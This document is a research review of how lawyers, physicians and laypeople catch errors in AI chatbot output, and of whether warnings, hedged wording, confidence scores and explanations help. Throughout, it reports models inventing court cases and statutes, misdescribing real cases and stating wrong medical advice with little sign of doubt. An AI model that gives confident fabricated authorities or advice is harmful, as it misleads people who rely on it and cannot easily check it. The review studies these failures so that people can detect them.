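The quality gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. A supervising lawyer therefore has less reason to treat a well-organised memo as a sign of careful research when the writer used AI. Both tools date from 2024, so the error counts are weak evidence about current products.

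### Explanations from sanctioned lawyers

In 2025, reporters at the technology news site 404 Media started with a public database of more than 410 court cases involving AI hallucinations and obtained records in which lawyers formally explained how false material got into their filings or apologized for it. *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* presents a selection of these statements.

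Most often, the lawyers blamed an assistant. In Indiana, a lawyer with three days to file had a paralegal draft the brief and did not review it carefully. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal, and one in Arizona relied on a brief writer described as experienced and credentialed. These lawyers may not have known the text was machine-written. They judged the draft by the person who gave it to them, whose past work would not have suggested invented cases.

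Other lawyers trusted a legal research product. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used the AI tool in Lexis, a major legal research service, without noticing a problem, and ignored its warning to double-check citations. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with a Westlaw product that she mistook for the ordinary case database. The product was AI-assisted, so her check was not independent of AI.

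The lawyers also mentioned illness, a spouse's death, malware and an internet outage on the night of a deadline. Several said they had been in a hurry, and a later trial at the University of Minnesota offers some support for that excuse. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 law students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of the memos got modestly worse. But all the students had the same 20 minutes, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from haste and how much from the AI.

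Lawyers' accounts of their own state of mind are weak evidence when they face sanctions. Courts tend to punish an oversight less severely than a deception, so a lawyer has good reason to claim ignorance, and blaming a paralegal or a computer shifts some of the responsibility. The judge in *Mata* rejected part of Schwartz's account. These accounts are also a skewed sample, because a lawyer who finds an invented case before filing never has to explain it to a judge.

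The lawyers' admissions that they did not check the citations are more credible than their excuses, because they were admitting to neglecting a duty. If these admissions are true, most of the 18 accounts describe lawyers who signed a document without looking up what it cited, rather than lawyers who examined an invented case and found it convincing, so better fabrications would have made no difference to them.

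### What a check costs

If a case exists, one search is usually enough to confirm it. A failed search is less conclusive, and Liu and colleagues note that nonexistent cases can take significant time to check. The lawyer drafting the brief can avoid that work by dropping any case that doesn't turn up, but an opponent or judge who wants to say the case was fabricated has to search further.

To check whether a real case supports a claim, a lawyer has to read the case, and a page number saves time only if the cited page contains the point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis often misdescribe the cases they cite. For example, a lawyer might ask whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, get the answer that the courts are split, and then open the cited case to find that it does not match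 the tool's description.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and looking one up takes a minute, while reading enough of it to confirm a claim takes 20. Checking that all 30 exist takes half an hour, and checking that they support the brief takes ten hours. A check is worth making if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the time the check takes. For the longer check to be as worthwhile as the shorter one, a misdescribed case would have to be 20 times as likely as an invented one, or 20 times as harmful.

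A lawyer short of time will tend to check that the cited cases exist without reading them. This catches invented cases but misses real ones that the draft misdescribes. The Wollongong assignments fit this pattern, though they would also fit if the models had invented few sources. Some filers skip even this one-minute search, so invented cases still reach the courts along with misdescribed ones.

A Texas lawyer in 404 Media's review responded by requiring staff to print every cited case and highlight the passage they relied on. This makes the drafter find the support, so the lawyer who signs only has to read the highlighted passage. It also exposes nonexistent cases, because staff cannot print them. A highlighted passage can still mislead if the court was only describing an argument it went on to reject.

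Checking the cited case does not catch every error. John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law, ten of them on specific performance (an order to carry out a contract) and recent changes to it. Until an amendment in 2018, Indian judges had wide discretion over whether to grant such orders. ChatGPT answered seven of the ten correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments outweighs the new rule. A wrong answer could therefore cite a real judgment that fully supports it but is no longer good law. To catch this, the lawyer has to check whether the rule has since changed, as well as check the case.

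*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, describes omissions as the hardest errors to find, because the reviewer has to redo the research to discover them. Williams lists what lawyers can do when checking takes a lot of work. They can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts they can verify, or check everything. They can also verify what is practical, accept the risk on the rest and sign, but this option is the most likely to let misdescribed cases and omissions through.

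Lawyers disagree about whether checking cancels out the time AI saves. Alimardani thinks traditional research may be quicker for some tasks than using AI and verifying everything. Clio argues that links to sources let a lawyer review an authority quickly, often in seconds per claim. It concedes, however, that retrieval shifts the risk from invented authorities to real ones that the tool mischaracterises. A lawyer can find an opinion faster with a link, but reading it still takes as long.

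Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that checking is not a new burden, because lawyers have always verified junior colleagues' memos. But a junior has normally read the cases in the memo and can answer questions about them, whereas the reviewer of an AI draft may be the first person to read the cases it cites.

The time savings in the Schwarcz trial are not conclusive, because the students' reported times included whatever checking they did, and a student who checked nothing would have looked more productive than one who read every case. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), an article for Insurance Thought Leadership, Schwarcz accepts that reviewing and correcting AI drafts was often slower than doing the work directly, but argues that newer tools have changed this.

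### The missing experiment on practising lawyers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives practising lawyers or judges fabricated authorities and counts how many they catch. Williams writes that existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but not how likely a person is to notice. He adds that reviewers can spot a fabricated citation but struggle with misinterpretations and omissions. This claim fits the costs described above, but without such an experiment it remains his judgement.

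A few studies come close to testing how lawyers respond to fabricated content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and an expert jury graded them. The judgments at first seemed legally valid to the jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some of the statutes cited did not exist. Experts can evidently find such errors when they are grading the text, but a judge with a full docket may miss them.

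*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) had 75 lawyers and law students rate the correctness and language of documents labelled as written by AI or by a person. The study tested how people respond to the label and did not test whether they notice false statements.

In the largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to training with or without JudgeGPT. This assistant retrieves Pakistani cases and statutes, with footnotes that open the passages it used. Some of the judges with access also had training specific to the tool. In a district with a median share of such judges, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The training also shifted judges' use of the tool from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify, towards tasks such as improving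 a text.

Appeals are a poor measure of whether judges caught fabrications. A judgment that cites an invented precedent is appealed only if the losing side notices the fabrication or objects to the outcome for some other reason. The measures of writing quality are also poor for this purpose, since a fabricated authority need not make a judgment harder to read.

A trial could fill this gap by giving 200 practising lawyers a draft brief with 40 citations and asking them to get it ready for filing. They would not be told to look for fabrications, because that would make them unusually alert. Each draft would contain one invented case and one misdescribed case, both taken from a current model's mistakes so that the researchers did not choose how hard the errors were to spot. The lawyers would use their normal databases, and software would record which opinions they opened and for how long.

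With 200 lawyers, the trial could estimate the catch rate for each kind of error to within about 7 percentage points. The false-alarm rate would come from how often lawyers flagged the 38 sound citations. If a random half of the lawyers had two hours and the rest had a full day, the trial could also test the excuse that lawyers miss errors because they are rushed, with a margin of about 14 points. A further group could receive a draft that replaced the invented case with a statement that the model found no authority for the point. Comparing this group's briefs with the others would show whether lawyers do better work with that statement than with an invented case.

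## Experiments with patients and people seeking legal advice

Patients and people with legal problems often ask a chatbot because they have no expert to ask, so they have little to compare the answer with. In the skin-cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, laypeople judging photographs lost up to 21 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. Other experiments used written advice, which is closer to what people get when they ask about a cough or an eviction notice.

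### Medical answers from doctors and a model

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people to judge answers to real questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) Some answers came from HealthTap's doctors and others from a 2022 version of GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers sorted these answers into high and low accuracy.

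In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, close to what random guessing would give. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people judged the answers themselves without knowing the source.

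| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers as invalid, and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the others.

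One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". This cautious-sounding answer left open a possibility the doctor had ruled out. The model may have confused the condition with emphysema, a lung disease that surgeons do sometimes treat this way. A reader would have to know both conditions to notice the mistake.

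However, some of the answers labeled "low accuracy" may have been incomplete rather than false, since three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough for that label. The four physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the model's answers and the doctors'. Some of the answers that laypeople accepted may therefore have been acceptable. But the doctors' answers were a weak standard for comparison, since some were hasty forum replies with typing errors.

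### Legal advice from lawyers and a model

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit forum, and got one short answer to each from a lawyer and another from GPT-4o. Each participant saw nine answers from lawyers and nine from GPT-4o.

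In one experiment, 110 people rated nine answers by lawyers and nine by a model, using a scale from 1 to 6 for how likely it was that a lawyer had written each one. The researchers summarised the ratings as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen lawyer's answer above a randomly chosen model's answer, with ties counting as half. The average AUC was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

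The other 178 people rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9. When they did not know the source, they rated the model's advice above the lawyers', by 7.23 to 6.74 in one experiment and 7.08 to 6.82 in a repeat with new participants. A group that knew the source rated the two about equally, at 7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers, so naming the model did not make people warier of it. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) similarly reports that people who correctly recognised a model's answers still rated them above those of therapists.

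Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so their participants may have preferred the model for good reasons, though some of the published examples suggest otherwise. One householder wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o advised complying with the council and cited sections of two Acts. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material are not restricted except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, a householder who followed the model's advice might give up a lawful fence.

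Another question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer did not accept that title and presumed the notice meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. GPT-4o repeated the title and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The models in the Mount Sinai test similarly elaborated on diseases that did not exist. The lawyer's "I presume" expresses honest ignorance, but a layperson could easily take it for a weaker answer.

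It is unclear why people preferred the model's advice. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words compared with 170, but a standard readability formula scored them as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants mistook complexity for quality, or that the model sounded surer than lawyers, who tend to hedge, but they tested neither explanation.

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, found that 21% of its more than 900 participants had previously asked a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of them considered the advice credible and acted on it. The participants then consulted a chatbot about a legal scenario, some after reading a warning and others after reading a marketing claim about GPT-4's bar exam results. Neither message significantly changed their trust, though trust alone does not show whether they would have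 noticed a wrong answer.

### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

A better test is whether people keep a chatbot's correct suggestions and drop its wrong ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preregistered trial published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the British public written medical scenarios and had most of them consult one of three chatbots from 2024. Participants then listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Four physicians had written the lists of correct conditions.

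The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is less than five percentage points better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. If everything users listed came from the chatbots, they dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions but also about 31% of the correct ones.

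Many of these wrong suggestions were probably not confabulations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. But some errors had nothing to do with missing details. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, yet the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

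In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues directly asked 30 laypeople and 30 people with a degree in health or medicine whether health answers contained hallucinations. Each participant judged 50 answers in two hours. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, and for about three quarters of them it was told to be plausible but incorrect.

On questions based on health articles, laypeople were right about 67% of the answers and the trained group about 81%. On questions that the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, the figures were 51% and 59%. Accuracy is a poor measure because someone who flagged every answer would have scored more than 70% on both sets. The published figures for the health articles imply that laypeople caught about 59% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones, while the trained group caught about 78% and wrongly flagged 10%. Training seems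 to have helped people find more errors with little increase in wrong flags. These estimates are rough, because the paper also reports near-perfect agreement between the trained group and the intended labels, which does not fit such low accuracy.

| Study | How laypeople rejected an item | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Called the answer invalid | 13% | 5% |
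| Bean and colleagues | Left the suggested condition off their list | 44% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, health articles | Marked the answer as hallucinated | 59% | 9% |

The table compares very different tasks. People who left a condition off a list did not necessarily think it was wrong, and the deliberately produced errors may have been cruder than natural ones. Still, people caught the largest share of errors where researchers had explained what hallucinations were and told them to look for them, instructions that patients at home do not get.

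### What people say alerts them

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Participants also described answers that were inconsistent or conflicted with what they already knew.

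These cues would expose some of the errors in the MEDHALU experiment. One answer blamed food allergies on fresh fruit and then recommended a diet of fresh fruit, a contradiction that anyone who reads to the end can see. Another blamed pneumonia on cold air and dairy products. Many people have heard that cold weather causes pneumonia, so their prior knowledge would make that answer more convincing. GPT-3's reply about lung surgery is consistent and reasonable in tone, and most people know nothing that would contradict it.

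The participants' accounts suggest more skill than the experiments found, perhaps because people can describe only the errors they noticed.

In the survey, 38% of participants said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", which misses most confabulations because they usually seem correct and clear. The self-reports are also doubtful, since some people who said they always checked admitted elsewhere that they accepted summaries without question. The same paper cites an industry survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output.

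*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice and separated three steps that researchers often merge: suspecting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured suspicion or checking. So when a user follows a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error. The difference affects which remedy would help, because a link to a source is little use to someone who does not doubt the answer.

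### What a second source can do

Physicians and lawyers can often answer a question themselves, but laypeople usually ask because they can't. The trained participants in the MEDHALU experiment said they combined what they knew with reference sites, including WebMD and that of Britain's National Health Service. Anyone can open those two sites, so access to information explains only part of the gap between trained and lay readers. Trained readers probably also know better which sentences to look up.

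A second source helps most when the answer contains a definite fact and there is an obvious place to check it. A patient can check the drug label to see whether sotorasib targets G12C or G12D, even without knowing what those terms mean. A litigant can likewise look up a cited court case.

It helps less when the question is how a rule applies. The householder with the metal fence could find the height limits in the planning order that the lawyer cited, but would also need to know whether the house was in a conservation area and whether the council's refusal changed anything. If the two sources conflict, a layperson may not be able to tell which is right, though the conflict is a good reason to ask a professional.

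The second source must also be independent of the first. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in which five chatbots answered 250 health questions and refused only two. Their references were on average only 40% complete, and some were fabricated. Asking a second chatbot is better than nothing, but models can share errors. All six in Demir's test chose the same wrong holding. Asking the same chatbot again might have exposed the contradictory advice about the brain haemorrhage, but it would not expose an error that the chatbot makes every time.

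A good second source doesn't help someone who sees no reason to open it. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, but that explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

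Laypeople have one advantage over experts in that they know the facts of their own case. A patient who reads "denies chest pain" in a visit summary knows whether anyone asked about chest pain, and a tenant knows whether the landlord agreed to allow a dog. Participants in the experiments by Shekar, Schneiders, Bean and their colleagues could not use this knowledge, because they were reading about someone else's symptoms or dispute.

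## Tests of warnings, hedged wording and confidence scores

Developers can add a sign of doubt to an answer whose wording shows none. The simplest is a fixed line under the chat window warning that the system makes mistakes. More specific signals include "I'm not sure" before a doubtful answer, a confidence score beside it, or a coloured light that changes from case to case. Researchers have tested all of these on readers, often with medical questions.

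### When a signal carries information

Hedges help readers find wrong answers only if they appear in a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges some of the 100 with "I think" or "possibly".

| Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Total hedged | Error rate, hedged | Error rate, unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 20% | 20% |
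| 60% | 10% | 20 | 60% | 10% |
| 24.7% | 11.1% | about 14 | 36% | 17% |

In the first row, hedged answers are wrong no more often than the others, so a reader learns nothing from the hedge. In the second, a reader who checked only the 20 hedged answers would find 12 of the 20 errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured the hedging rates used in the third row in five models with downloadable weights. At those rates, a reader who checked only the hedged answers would find about five of the 20 errors.

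A warning, hedge or confidence score can make people trust a chatbot less without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader sees 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers these rates to 70% and 50%, the reader rejects four more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones. If it lowers only the second rate, to 50%, the reader rejects the same four wrong answers and no more right ones. In signal detection terms, the first warning changes the reader's criterion (their general willingness to accept answers), while the second improves their sensitivity (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones).

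To tell whether a warning helps people judge a model's answers or only makes them more sceptical, researchers need to measure both how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help. When the physician was first wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was first right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 64.6% of the time. A warning that only made these physicians more sceptical would raise the second figure and lower the first.

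### General disclaimers

A disclaimer that appears under every answer cannot mark out the wrong ones, but it could still prompt readers to check.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases by choosing between two diagnoses. The student then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

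These students trusted ChatGPT little to begin with, so a warning could not reduce their trust by much. The researchers measured trust as "weight of advice", which is 0 for someone who ignores an adviser and 1 for someone who adopts the advice completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. A warning might have a larger effect on people who usually follow the chatbot's advice.

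The trial could also have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.46 to 2.59, is compatible with a warning that halved the odds of switching or one that doubled them. The researchers had made every case fit both diagnoses, so the advice was never clearly wrong, and the trial measured whether students took advice, not whether they caught errors. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. This difference may reflect more careful reading, but it could be chance.

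Puppart and Aru gave high school seniors maths puzzles along with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Some had first read a general text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, but this did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions.

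*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading AI-generated article. Warning people beforehand that AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the misinformation did reduce its influence, but that requires someone who already knows which statements are false.

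Warnings about a particular task seem more promising. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then used it for both tasks. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify the summaries ChatGPT produced. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths.

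Some of the students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and some said the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines, left them less time to check. If prior trust explains the difference, a warning works best on users who have no firm opinion yet, and the lawyer in Washington, DC, who ignored the warning in Lexis already had one.

The same article reports an experiment at the Wharton School that went further than a warning by giving participants feedback on each item and cash for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. A hospital or law firm could pay for accuracy but could not easily give feedback on each item, because someone would first have to find the errors.

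In their review of AI advisers run by organisations, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They add that organisations that post disclaimers usually advertise the same system as reliable. In one experiment they review, Jessica Bo and colleagues had 400 people solve logic problems from the American law school admission test or estimate quantities in images. The experiment tested three measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice from which users had to work out the answer themselves. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some set-ups. But they generally did not help people both follow good advice and reject bad advice, and some participants grew more confident after relying on the model when they should not have.

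A description of where a system tends to fail is more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions improved error detection in three kinds of task. A legal tool might carry a note that it often cites real cases for points they do not support. A lawyer who read the note would still not know which citation to doubt, but would have a reason to read the cases as well as check that they exist.

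### Hedged wording

Readers respond strongly to doubt expressed in the answer itself. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people look up medical information with a search engine that used a language model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that participants relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty was less effective.

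*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared many phrases expressing confidence or doubt in a trivia task where participants could use the model's answer or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on the model's answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". If models used them accurately, such phrases could help readers see which answers need checking.

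Sadi and colleagues measured how far models are from doing that. They put 142 factual questions to five models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that left out what it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked each answer as right or wrong and as hedged or not.

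The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The area under the curve, the measure used in the legal-advice experiments, was 0.56, so hedged wording separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance.

The incomplete questions are the closest test of honest ignorance, because nobody could know which chief they referred to. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

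These rates depend on what counts as a hedge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and marking the wording again. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and they ran with little or no extra reasoning. A chatbot with other instructions might hedge more, but that helps only if it hedges wrong answers more often than right ones.

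A hedge can also apply to the wrong part of an answer. When GPT-3 wrote "not guaranteed" about lung surgery, the phrase cast doubt on how well the operation would work, but not on whether it was the right treatment.

Some evidence suggests that better-placed hedges would help. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, published in 2025, that matched the confidence expressed in a model's explanations to its internal probabilities. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's real accuracy and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method works only if those probabilities are accessible and informative. The review also lists cues that have changed users' behaviour, including an explicit statement that no source data exist. Such a statement is close to a plain "I don't know", but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a company's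 chatbot would volunteer it.

### Scores for words, claims and whole answers

A number or a colour can show degrees of doubt without changing the text. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three such displays with no display. They recruited 192 Americans who had a university degree and didn't work in medicine, 48 for each version. Everyone answered the same eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, of which four were right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

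One group saw a single score for the whole answer, which the model gave when prompted to rate its confidence. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third saw the answer's words highlighted in red, with a darker shade for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
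|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores for each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading of each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Word shading made people agree with the model about six points more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. They relied on the model more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the opposite of what a warning should achieve. The study did not establish why, but perhaps the unshaded words looked as if somebody had checked them.

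Word probabilities are also a poor guide to facts. A model may give "typically" a low probability only because "usually" would fit equally well, and the shading would then mark a choice of wording rather than a doubtful fact. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings, but the model has to answer the same question several times.

The scores for each claim did not change how often people agreed with the model, but people checked less often when they saw them. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. One participant had not verified anything because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

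Searching less is not necessarily harmful. With the claim scores, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the model had got wrong and only 15.7% of those it had got right, so they cut back most where a search was least needed. But they were no more accurate than people without a display. Searching does not guarantee a correct answer either. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

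The comparison is limited as evidence about displays in general. The researchers produced the three kinds of score by different methods and displayed them differently, so the results may reflect the method or the visual design as much as the level of detail. They also kept whatever scores the model gave, including overconfident ones, and a display of accurate scores might have done better.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) assigned confidence scores at random, so the scores did not depend on whether a reply was correct. They showed each of 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot reply about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical reply gave the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct version started at 100 mg twice a day and the false one at 500 mg, and both ended with advice to consult a health professional.

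Participants saw replies with a randomly assigned signal of high or low confidence. Some saw a label, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and others read a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. They rated the accuracy of replies with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. The averages for correct and false replies were also 3.77 and 3.62. The signal changed ratings as much as correctness did, and it changed them for both correct and false replies.

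The shift was small, which suggests that even a perfectly accurate score would not have changed many minds in this setting. But people have little reason to study a screenshot of someone else's question, and a patient with a prescription might pay more attention. The experiment also measured only ratings, so it does not show whether anyone would take the dose.

People may not understand what such a score means. In interviews for the same study, some of the eight participants took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so the user would not need to. Someone who read "85%" as a 15% chance of error might still look up a dose.

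People still want these signals. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 77% said the same about legal matters. But asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways they checked its replies. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources, which gave them evidence from outside the model.

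### Explanations for and against an answer

An explanation can also help people spot a wrong answer if its reasoning is visibly weak. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using people who could not easily solve the problems themselves. They gave high school graduates, 25 for each of five versions of the experiment, eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was right on four and wrong on four, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

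| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

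Showing people an argument for the answer made them accept more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. When they saw arguments for and against it, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures do not fully support that. Showing the model's full reasoning produced just as large a difference between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and it did not increase acceptance of wrong answers compared with showing the bare answer. The two-sided version differs in that people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

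Two-sided explanations may suit people better when they have no answer of their own. On the small number of problems that participants said they knew at once, they correctly judged 80.0% of the answers shown without explanation, but only 61.5% of those shown with arguments on both sides. An argument against a right answer can mislead someone who would otherwise have recognised that it was right. If the result holds up, patients and specialists would need different displays.

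The claim diagram in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues also showed arguments for and against, but did not improve accuracy. The two studies differ in many ways, including whether participants had a search engine, and people who can look up the answer have less need of arguments about it.

### Alerts from outside the answer

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also be unable to flag its answer as unreliable. Another option is to have something else assess the answer. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to their trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores.

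Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each case.

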